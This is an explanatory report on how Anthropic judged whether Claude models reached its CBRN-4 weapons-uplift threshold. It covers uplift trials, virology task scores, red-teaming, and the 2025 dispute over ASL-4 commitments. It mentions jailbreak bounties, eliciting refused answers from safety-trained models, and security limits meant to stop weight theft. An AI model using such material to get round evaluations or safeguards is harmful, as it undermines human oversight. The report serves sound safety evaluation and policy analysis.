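# Anthropic's CBRN-4 rule-outs for Claude models, 2024 to 2026

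## What is CBRN-4, and what does it mean to rule it out?

CBRN-4 was Anthropic's name for a level of ability at which an AI model could substantially help a state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic added this level to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in March 2025. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and replaced the level with a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. For each major Claude release in between, the company had to decide whether it could rule out that the model had reached CBRN-4. It did so each time, but with declining confidence, and recorded its decisions in system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, dated May, the company believed its models were "significantly far away" from the threshold. By November, in Anthropic's *System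 Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, it called the rule-out "less clear" than it would like.

### Thresholds and safeguards

The RSP is a voluntary policy, first published in September 2023, that sets the protections Anthropic must put around a model according to the model's dangerous abilities. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described the principle as one of "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company brings in stricter safeguards. The conditional form let Anthropic make promises about risks that did not yet exist.

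The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability that Anthropic sets in advance, and the "then" is a set of required safeguards. Anthropic groups these safeguards into numbered AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. Each level has a Deployment Standard, which covers misuse by people with access to the model, and a Security Standard, which covers theft of the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without Anthropic's protections.

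ASL-2 was the baseline for every Claude model when Anthropic introduced CBRN-4. It includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests, a bounty for reports of universal jailbreaks (prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards), and security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires stronger safeguards against misuse and stronger security. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes separate language models that monitor inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. It also describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are a large file, these limits make them harder to copy unnoticed.

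Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, requires ASL-3 security to protect model weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It deliberately excludes state programs that target Anthropic specifically. The reason it gives is that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those programs' ability to do harm. For weapons, that testing is the CBRN-4 assessment. A rule-out therefore also served as Anthropic's justification for not defending its weights against the most capable states.

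### CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 side by side

Version 2.1 contains two weapons thresholds. They differ mainly in who receives the help.

| | CBRN-3 | CBRN-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "Moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" |
| How much help | "Significantly help" them make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | "Substantially uplift" their ability to develop CBRN weapons |
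| Working definition | What attackers with funding, up to a year and no special expertise could achieve with the model, compared with the online resources of 2023 | Raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team |
| Safeguards | ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards | ASL-4 Standards "expected", with their content left to a later update |

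Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from May 14, 2025 until the 2026 rewrite, kept both definitions unchanged.

The actor in CBRN-4 is a state program that already employs people who know the field. A model that can only repeat what a trained biologist knows would give such a program almost nothing, though it might help a novice. Tests for CBRN-4 therefore have to check whether a model can provide more than expert knowledge. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic said it had extended its CBRN-3 tests with more creative and generative tasks and with additional red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic did not specify what budget or headcount makes a program "moderately resourced".

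The working definition in the appendix is narrower than the headline one. It leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it refers to a group of junior scientists instead of a state program. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic described the threshold differently, as lifting a "second-tier" state bioweapons program to the "sophistication and success" of a first-tier one. The end result is much the same in both descriptions, but a state program that has been running for years probably needs different help than a group of junior scientists does.

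Anthropic does not put a number on "substantially uplift". Uplift means how much more a person or group can do with the model than without it. For CBRN-3, Anthropic specified the comparison by naming the online resources of 2023, the attacker's time and the attacker's lack of expertise, though it conceded in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice. The definition of CBRN-4 has no such terms, but the same footnote makes 2023 the reference year for the whole policy.

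Anthropic then gave three examples of how the uplift might come about: "novel weapons design", a substantial acceleration of existing processes, or a "dramatic reduction in technical barriers". The examples follow "such as" and are joined by "or", so the list is not complete and any one of them would be enough. A model that produced no original ideas could still cross CBRN-4 by helping a program build a known weapon much sooner or get past a step where it had been stuck.

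Version 2.1 gives little detail about what would follow if a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it "expect[ed]" CBRN-4 to require the ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards and planned to explain later what those involved. The closest it came to a description was in the entry for a different threshold, on automated AI research, which describes the ASL-4 Security Standard as one that would protect against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic did commit to describing the safeguards for any threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

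Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but was now treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model with no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and Anthropic later added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The copy of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which are tests to show that a model is getting close to the next level. The changelog of version 2.1 of the policy supports this criticism. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had decided not to keep the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because doing so would add "unnecessary complexity". Anthropic had therefore described a threshold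 in words, but had not published what protections would follow or which test results would show that a model had reached it.

### Ruling out and ruling in

"Rule-out" has two uses in Anthropic's documents. In the full sense, it is a finding that a model falls sufficiently far below a threshold. A "rule-out evaluation" is a single test that can contribute to such a finding.

These tests check for an ability that any model dangerous at the given level should have. A model that fails very likely lacks the dangerous ability, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model has it, because a model might pass and still fall short. For example, a weapons program needs the knowledge that a written test measures, but it also needs a great deal that no written test covers. Anthropic writes in the Opus 4.5 system card that crossing the threshold of a rule-out evaluation "does not automatically imply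 a rule-in". The test is then no longer useful for ruling the ability out.

Rule-in evaluations test for positive evidence that a model has the ability. They set a higher bar, requiring consistent, reliable performance, and are much harder to run because they typically involve trials with human participants. A positive result does not automatically decide the question, because the company's leaders weigh it with everything else.

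Some test results neither rule a capability in nor rule it out. For one group of long, multi-step virology tasks, used at the CBRN-3 level, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as a rule-out, a score above 80% as a rule-in, and a score in between as a reason for more testing. The company later called the general problem a "zone of ambiguity". By February 2026, Anthropic wrote, its models passed most of the quick and easy biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but those tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high either. Longer studies might settle the question, but they take so long that more powerful models are released before the studies finish.

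Under the RSP, if Anthropic cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, it must treat the model as having passed that threshold. In a footnote to version 2.1, Anthropic anticipated a "substantial period" in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule the threshold out. Higher protections are therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous, since Anthropic may have applied them only because it could not rule the threshold out.

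Trials with people measure uplift directly. One group works on a task with ordinary internet access, and another group does the same task with the model as well. Anthropic divides the second group's average score by the first's, so if the control group scores 20% and the assisted group 50%, the uplift is 2.5. In a CBRN-3 trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable. It treated an uplift of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, as significant additional risk.

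A ratio like this depends heavily on the control group's score. If the control group averages 25%, the uplift cannot exceed 4, even if everyone in the assisted group gets a perfect score. Experts should do better unaided than novices, so the ratio has less room to rise when they attempt the same task. This is a problem for CBRN-4, which by definition concerns help given to experts.

### What Anthropic has to show

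Under version 2.1 of the policy, a new model needs a comprehensive assessment only if it is "notably more capable" than the last model that had one, or if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of making the policy work, calls for one. Anthropic defined "notably more capable" as either a fourfold increase in effective compute on risk-relevant tests (an improvement equal to what four times the training computation would bring) or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in finetuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

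The company must then show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The showing has four parts, and they apply to CBRN-4 as they do to CBRN-3:

1. Threat model mapping. Anthropic makes a compelling case that it has identified the most likely and consequential combinations of actor, attack pathway, bottleneck and harm, and that no threat it has left untested carries a substantial amount of risk.
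2. Evaluations. Tests provide strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Anthropic also has to explain the results and check that a low score reflects the model's ability and not a flaw in the test. Findings from outside evaluators go in where they exist.
3. Elicitation. Researchers try to get the best performance they can out of the model, with the finetuning, software tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could bring to bear, and still do not get sufficiently useful results.
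4. Forecasting. Anthropic makes informal estimates of how far further training and better elicitation will raise the scores before the next round of testing.

For CBRN-4, the first difficulty is threat model mapping. A test can show that a model lacks "the requisite skills" only if someone knows which skills a state program is short of. In May 2025 Anthropic described its work on threat models at this level as "still preliminary", so the other three parts of the assessment depended on unfinished work from the start. Forecasting is also uncertain. Anthropic wanted some headroom because an outsider might steal a model, or modify it through the company's own finetuning products, in the months after testing, but it admitted that such effects are very difficult to estimate.

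A released Claude model refuses many questions about weapons, so its scores would understate what someone with stolen weights or a good jailbreak could get from it. To improve elicitation, Anthropic also tests helpful-only versions of the model, which have no harmlessness training. It runs its evaluations on several snapshots from different points in training and uses the best score from any snapshot in the final assessment. Taking the maximum is a sensible precaution, because removing refusals does not guarantee the highest score. On one virology task, Anthropic found that the versions of the Claude 4 models with full safety training did better than the helpful-only ones.

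Anthropic sometimes has to run its slowest tests before a model is finished. For Claude Opus 4.5, it ran its red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier helpful-only snapshot, then used automated tests to argue that this snapshot was as capable as the released version.

### Who decides

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests the model and writes a capability report that sets out the evidence and makes the case about each threshold. Another internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, independently reviews and criticizes that report. Both documents go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide without a binding formula. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic described the thresholds on individual tests as reference points for a judgment on the "totality of the evidence".

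Anthropic consults external experts on the results. Before a release, the two decision-makers must also share their decision, the report and the feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy. Version 2.1 does not require either body or anyone outside Anthropic to approve the finding that a model is below CBRN-4. Anthropic also promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures.

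### A worked example

In this invented example, Anthropic trains a new model, Model A. Automated tests show a fivefold gain in effective compute over the last model that got a comprehensive assessment, so Model A gets one too.

The testers begin with CBRN-3. A helpful-only snapshot scores 65% on the long virology tasks, in the middle zone between 50% and 80%. In an uplift trial, novices average 20% with internet access alone and 68% when they also have Model A. This 3.4-fold uplift is above the 2.8 Anthropic would accept but below the 5 it would regard as significant additional risk. Every plan still contains errors that would have made it fail. The Frontier Red Team reports these results, and the Alignment Stress Testing team argues that the errors provide little reassurance. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer conclude that they cannot show the model is sufficiently far below CBRN-3.

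Nobody has shown that Model A crossed CBRN-3, but Anthropic must act as though it had. It must meet the ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards and notify a US government entity that the model needs more than ASL-2. To establish that ASL-3 is enough, it must also carry out a follow-up assessment of whether the model has reached CBRN-4.

The testers now ask whether Model A would help people who are already experts. Model A fails to complete most of the computational design tasks. Specialists who use it write somewhat better plans than those who don't, but their plans still have critical errors. Red-teamers report that it adds little to what they could do alone. After the same two-team review, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge that the model is far enough below CBRN-4 for Anthropic to release it under ASL-3.

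*Activating ASL3 Protections* states that Anthropic may remove or adjust the ASL-3 measures if later testing shows that a model has not passed the relevant threshold.

If Model A had also failed the second rule-out, the RSP would have offered much less guidance. Under version 2.1, Anthropic may deploy or even store a model only if the model is far enough below all the thresholds for ASL-2, or if ASL-3 is in place and the model is far enough below the next set. Model A would have met neither condition, so Anthropic would have had to write the ASL-4 Standards and then meet them. The RSP has fallback steps for when Anthropic cannot meet a standard in time, from temporary measures up to withdrawing the model or deleting its weights, but Anthropic wrote them for ASL-3.

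## How were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet judged before CBRN-4 existed?

Anthropic judged these models only against its ASL-3 thresholds because it had not yet written any higher ones. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, an upgraded version with the same name in October 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, five weeks before CBRN-4 took effect. It released all three under ASL-2 and made no finding about state weapons programs for any of them at the time. Any claim that Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is therefore an inference from a lower threshold.

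| Date | What Anthropic published | What it had settled about ASL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | RSP 1.0 | A promise to define it by the time models reached ASL-3 |
| June 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No change |
| October 15, 2024 | RSP 2.0 | Thresholds still in preparation |
| October 22, 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No change |
| February 24, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No change |
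| March 31, 2025 | RSP 2.1 | CBRN-4 threshold, with safeguards left for later |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | First releases after CBRN-4 |

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

There is little published evidence on how Claude 3.5 Sonnet was judged. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* covers weapons testing in a few paragraphs and includes no scores. Anthropic explained that the model fell short of the fourfold increase in effective compute that would have triggered the company's full testing protocol, but said it ran some tests anyway. For CBRN risks, it used automated tests of the model's knowledge and measured how much the model improved the work of non-experts.

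Before testing, Anthropic set numerical "thresholds of concern", intended as conservative signs that a model was approaching ASL-3. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had crossed one, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the evaluation team leads and outside experts would have met to decide whether the model needed closer testing or stronger protections. It crossed none. Anthropic did not publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to crossing one.

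The model's safety training also interfered with the tests. Anthropic used internal research techniques to get answers the model would normally refuse to give, then used those answers to estimate how a helpful-only version would have done. It warned that the estimate might be too low, because a safety-trained model may hedge even when it answers. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic also admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

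Anthropic added new baselines and manual red-teaming when it tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, described in its *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024. It found stronger performance in every risk area, but nothing that required ASL-3 safeguards "at this time". The upgraded model could also operate a computer by reading screenshots. Anthropic thought this unlikely to change the weapons risk unless the model also did well enough on tests of knowledge and skill. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested the model before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* is their published overview.

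Anthropic did not discuss state programs in either addendum. It reached the June verdict under version 1.0 of the RSP, which defined an ASL-3 model as one that would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe by spreading capabilities, lowering costs or "enabling new methods of attack". That definition covered any kind of attacker, so a model that could design new weapons for a state would have met it. But the evidence for the June verdict came from tests of help to non-experts. A week before the October upgrade came out, version 2.0 narrowed the CBRN threshold to help for people with basic technical backgrounds.

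### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* contains much more evidence, including scores. The company tested six snapshots of the model, two of them helpful-only. The first results showed what Anthropic called "complex patterns", so the Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Stress Testing team went through several rounds of argument instead of the usual single critique.

The main human test was an uplift trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its safeguards. Anthropic ran the trial once with its own employees and once with outside participants recruited through the company Sepal. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

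Sepal's participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic's employees averaged 27% and 57%. Both pairs give an uplift of about 2.1, which is below the 2.8 Anthropic considered acceptable. To pass 2.8, the assisted groups would have had to average about 67% and 76%, so the margin was fairly wide. But scores varied a lot between people, and one employee with access to the model scored 91%. Anthropic reported that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

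This trial could not have shown a fivefold uplift, the level Anthropic treated as significant additional risk, because the unaided scores were too high. Even perfect scores in the assisted group would have given ratios of only 4.2 and 3.7. Anthropic's preregistered absolute threshold, an average score of 80% in the assisted group, was more useful.

In the Claude 4 system card three months later, Anthropic used a revised grading rubric and put the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.53, down from 2.1. Both figures are below 2.8, so the verdict is the same, but the change shows how much the measure depends on the grading. Assisted participants scored 110% higher than unaided ones under the old rubric and 53% higher under the new one, so about half of the measured benefit disappeared. The new rubric may have marked assisted plans down or given unaided plans more credit, and the ratio alone doesn't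 reveal which. Anthropic had derived its limits of 2.8 and 5 from an analysis of real-world risk, which did not change when the rubric did. The 1.53 figure is better for comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with later models, because with the older figure part of the difference would come from the change in grading.

The other biological tests gave a mixed picture:

- In three days of red-teaming, Deloitte's experts found the model sometimes more accurate than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but still prone to critical errors.
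- On 33 questions about biological weapons, graders preferred the model's answer to that of domain experts 17 times. Anthropic's threshold was 27.
- On the long, multi-step virology tasks, the model scored 69.7%, in the zone between rule-out and rule-in.
- On a set of virology questions with images, it was above the human baseline, as the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been.
- On a public benchmark of laboratory-related skills, scores were so high that Anthropic no longer considered the test a valid way to rule anything out.

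By February 2025, only about half of the biological tests still gave Anthropic reason to think that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the ASL-3 threshold. Its main evidence was that assisted participants and red-teamers kept running into mistakes that would have led to failure. Anthropic concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds, but saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

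That forecast is hard to score. Anthropic released its next two models together, Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. But Anthropic later explained that, after the 3.7 launch, it had decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted practice running them. Opus 4 would therefore have been released under ASL-3 whether or not the forecast was right.

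### Can the lower threshold settle the higher one?

In the CBRN section of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, Anthropic considered only help to novices. Version 2.0 of the RSP, the policy then in force, did not require it to look at state programs. The policy required a follow-up assessment for ASL-4 only if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below ASL-3.

There is still a case for inferring a rule-out, because a model needs much less capability to help a novice significantly than to help a program full of trained scientists. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't get novices to a workable plan, it presumably couldn't raise a team of biologists to world-class level either. Anthropic had assumed a similar order in version 1.0, where it wrote that it expected AI to raise the risk from "non-state attackers" first.

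The inference assumes that any model able to uplift a state could also uplift a novice. This is plausible but may not be true. In the uplift trial, a single critical error made a plan fail, because a novice would probably not notice it. A team of specialists might notice and correct the error, so they could benefit from a model that is excellent at one difficult step and unreliable at the rest, while a novice with the same model would still fail. CBRN-4 explicitly includes speeding up existing processes, and a model could speed up a program without helping with every step.

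Laboratory skill also separates the two cases. Anthropic was cautious about its high test scores partly because success can require specialized or tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up through practice, which standard biology tests don't cover. This requirement is much more reassuring about novices than about a state program, which already employs people with that knowledge. Anthropic also wrote that it was unsure how much hands-on skill mattered compared with book knowledge, and that some experts it surveyed thought the barrier might be overstated.

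Some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results would deserve closer examination if the user were an expert. Anthropic found that the model gave better advice on key steps than its predecessors, made fewer mistakes in critical steps and helped solve complex problems faster. It also beat domain experts on about half of the 33 weapons questions. None of this amounts to substantial uplift for a state, and a model that does worse than a typical specialist on the other half is far from able to turn a team of specialists into a world-class one. But Anthropic did not publish any trial comparing experts working with and without the model, which is the comparison needed to assess CBRN-4. The weapons questions come closest, though they compare the model with experts and don't measure how much it helps them.

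There is later, more direct evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the Claude 4 system card, published in May 2025, Anthropic judged that a helpful-only snapshot of the model was significantly far from ASL-4. Anthropic had defined CBRN-4 by then, so this was a judgment about the higher level itself. It was not part of the release decision in February, and it came from the same preliminary work on threat models as the judgments on the Claude 4 models. Still, it supports the inference at its weakest point.

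The judgment also applies fairly well to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card reports that the model performed about as well as the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the uplift trial, on the weapons questions and on the virology questions with images. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far from ASL-4, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a weaker model, very likely was too, and the original version from June 2024 was weaker still. Probably none of the three reached CBRN-4, though readers have to infer this for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

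Anthropic stored Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 security, which it had not designed to stop a capable intelligence service. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been useful to a state program in a way that novice trials could not detect, its weights would have had little protection from theft by that state.

### How Anthropic came to write an upper threshold

Anthropic had planned from the beginning to define its levels one at a time. In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it" and argued that definitions of every future level would almost certainly not last. So it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

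Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic made the promise more exact by committing to define ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It explained that this meant before it continued training a model past the point of triggering the ASL-3 evaluations. The ASL-4 entry in its overview of the levels contained only a commitment to define "capabilities and warning sign evaluations" before that training. Anthropic also committed to pause if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures, so a missing definition could in principle have delayed a model.

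While this first version was in force, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* restated the duty behind every later rule-out and called the most dangerous abilities "Red Line Capabilities".

Before version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL" for both models and the measures that protect them. In version 2.0 it used the term only for the measures, and moved the dangerous abilities into separate capability thresholds. "Defining ASL-4" could then mean writing down the abilities that would require it, the protections it consists of, or both. Much of the later dispute comes from that ambiguity.

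Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Instead, it would make a positive case that each model was far enough from a threshold. It said it made the change because fixed tests might miss new risks or set off false alarms, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The company wrote that it was "currently working on" further thresholds for ASL-4, and promised to assess any model that needed ASL-3 against those "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it.

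The lack of an upper threshold also left a gap in the security rules. In 2023, Anthropic wanted ASL-3 security to prevent states from stealing a model's weights "without significant expense". Version 2.0 introduced an exception, under which ASL-3 security did not have to stop state programs that specifically target Anthropic. It relied on further testing to justify the exception, but Anthropic did not yet have a threshold for that testing.

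By February 2025, Anthropic expected that its next model might well need ASL-3. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it could not deploy such a model without first checking it against ASL-4 thresholds. On March 31, Anthropic set those thresholds in version 2.1 of the policy, which added CBRN-4 and split the existing threshold for automated AI research into two levels.

The same update ended the 2023 promise. Anthropic thought keeping it would complicate the policy, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The thresholds in version 2.1 partly support this reasoning. AI R&D-4, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, requires only ASL-3 security and a written case about misalignment, despite the 4 in its name. But the difficulty of grouping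 thresholds into levels doesn't explain why Anthropic could not publish warning-sign tests for a single threshold such as CBRN-4.

On its web page of policy updates, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and listed the new CBRN threshold, the split in the AI research thresholds and the new commitment to reconsider the list. It did not mention there that it had dropped the old commitment, so readers could easily have missed the change.

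### The dispute of May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, so its launch was the natural time to check whether the company had kept its 2023 promise. Garrison Lovely, the freelance journalist who writes Obsolete, argued on launch day that Anthropic had quietly broken it. Others went further online, claiming that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4 at all.

An Anthropic staff member replied publicly that this was false, saying that the thresholds were in the current policy and that the company had tested Opus 4 against them before release. One critic who had made the stronger charge then withdrew it and apologized for overlooking the thresholds. The staff member also made a mistake, naming AI R&D-4 as an ASL-4 threshold. The threshold that requires ASL-4 security is AI R&D-5, a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Lovely accepted that the thresholds existed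 but maintained the narrower complaint that the original promise had also covered evaluations.

Anthropic's official answer was that later versions had superseded the 2023 text. This is partly fair, because Anthropic had said in version 1.0 that it would update the document and make "course corrections to existing levels", so readers could not have taken every line as permanent. When Lovely asked what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it, a spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not do so whenever it liked. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure is real, but it is internal to the company. It shows that Anthropic was entitled under its own rules to withdraw the promise, but not that it kept the promise.

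A commenter on the article wondered whether the deadline for Anthropic's promise had never arrived, since Anthropic had applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, without determining that the model had crossed the threshold. The 2023 wording makes this defense doubtful, because it tied the deadline to a model triggering the ASL-3 evaluations during training, and those evaluations were supposed to give warning before a model was definitely dangerous.

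The two sides were partly talking about different things. Anthropic did define the capability by adding CBRN-4 to its policy before Opus 4 came out, and it could test a model against that definition. It is less certain that Anthropic met the deadline set in 2023, which was tied to training an ASL-3 model rather than releasing it. CBRN-4 appeared less than two months before Opus 4, when much of the model's training may already have been over.

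Lovely was right about the tests. Anthropic did test Opus 4 for CBRN-4, but outsiders learned what the tests were only when they read the results, and they had no way to check beforehand what result would have counted as a warning.

Anthropic also left out the ASL-4 safeguards. In its most specific line about ASL-4 in the 2023 document, it promised only capabilities and evaluations, so a strict reader could say it never had to describe the safeguards at this stage. But when it "defined" ASL-2 and ASL-3 in that document, it included the safeguards for both, and a reader could reasonably have expected the same for ASL-4. In version 2.1, Anthropic left the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update". The next update, version 2.2, took effect on May 14, shortly before the launch of Opus 4. In that version, Anthropic amended a footnote about which insiders the ASL-3 Security Standard covers and did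 not change what it said about ASL-4.

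## Why did Claude Opus 4 get ASL-3 protections while ASL-4 was ruled out?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard on May 22, 2025. The RSP required that standard because Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below CBRN-3, the threshold for helping novices with weapons. ASL-3 was enough because Anthropic was confident that the model was far below CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programs. Claude Sonnet 4 came out the same day under ASL-2, since Anthropic believed it could still rule out CBRN-3 for that model.

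### How Anthropic reached the decision

Anthropic had already decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections, so it had little need to rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4. According to the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic focused its testing on ruling out ASL-4 for both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 only.

The test results then made the plan mandatory. Because Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3, the RSP required it to treat Opus 4 as having passed that threshold, put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, and run a follow-up assessment against CBRN-4 at the same time.

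Once the tests had failed to clear Opus 4, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 protections. Its own descriptions could suggest that this was optional. It called the use of ASL-3 "precautionary" and "provisional", and its launch announcement presented it as something the RSP "allows", since the company may protect a model more heavily than it is sure it needs to. "Precautionary" accurately described the evidence, because nobody had established that the model was dangerous. Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, quoted the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky."

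Anthropic had only a rough estimate of Opus 4's abilities. It could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, but it judged that even the highest plausible estimate fell well short of CBRN-4. On the tests Anthropic had designed for CBRN-4, Opus 4 did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company considered far from ASL-4.

The comparison is limited because the two thresholds concern different people. The evidence below is about novices, so it explains only why Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

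### The evidence on novices

Anthropic's main human test repeated the weapons-planning trial it had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this time with groups of eight to ten outside participants who had up to two days. Participants given a Claude model could also use its extended thinking mode and research tools, but got no guidance on using the tools well.

Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the control group, 63% for the group with Opus 4 and 42% for the group with Sonnet 4, each with a margin of 11 to 13 points. It put the uplift at 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, compared with 1.53 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the same rubric. Every participant, with or without a model, made at least one critical error.

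Deloitte's specialists also spent three days questioning the models, including helpful-only versions, about difficult problems in weapons development. They judged whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, with no numerical threshold to apply. They found "substantially increased risk" from Opus 4 in certain parts of weapons development. Sonnet 4 had improved in places, but not by enough to increase harm. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

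The long, multi-step virology tasks had the most worrying scores. A model working on its own with software tools had to plan the work and write laboratory instructions, and it succeeded only if it got every part right. The table lists these scores with the other tests Anthropic used for CBRN-3.

| Test | Anthropic's reference points | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift over internet alone | 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more significant additional risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
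| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rule-out, above 80% rule-in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2, success within five attempts | Below 50% rule-out, above 80% rule-in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Benchmark of laboratory-related skills | Human level on all four parts | Three of four | Close to human level on three |
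| Deloitte red-teaming | No fixed threshold | Substantially more risk in some areas | Some improvement |

Opus 4 therefore crossed the rule-in line on one of the two long virology tasks. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had reached CBRN-3, and wrote only that the scores increased its concern. This was probably right, because the 83% is the best result from five attempts, and a novice might not know which of the five to trust. The improvement over earlier models also came mostly from the design part of the tasks, and a real attacker would have to do the laboratory part too.

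Other results were reassuring. Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 on the weapons questions, and neither did better than earlier models, though Anthropic regarded the human grading as unreliable. No model completed a separate test that combined design work with getting past the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns biological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with Anthropic, and Anthropic does not publish them. The public case on chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons is in practice a statement that government partners have looked at them.

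### Why an uplift below 2.8 was not enough

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was in the range Anthropic had said would keep risk acceptable. If the trial had been the only evidence and the number exact, the company could have ruled out ASL-3. Instead, it judged the result "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out ASL-3.

The uplift figure was very imprecise. With a control average of 25%, the Opus 4 group would have passed 2.8 by averaging just over 70%, seven points more than it did. A smaller change in the control group's average would have been enough. If the unaided participants had averaged 22%, the Opus 4 group's actual score would have given an uplift of nearly 2.9. Groups of eight to ten people can easily differ by three points through chance alone, and the margins Anthropic reported were four times as wide.

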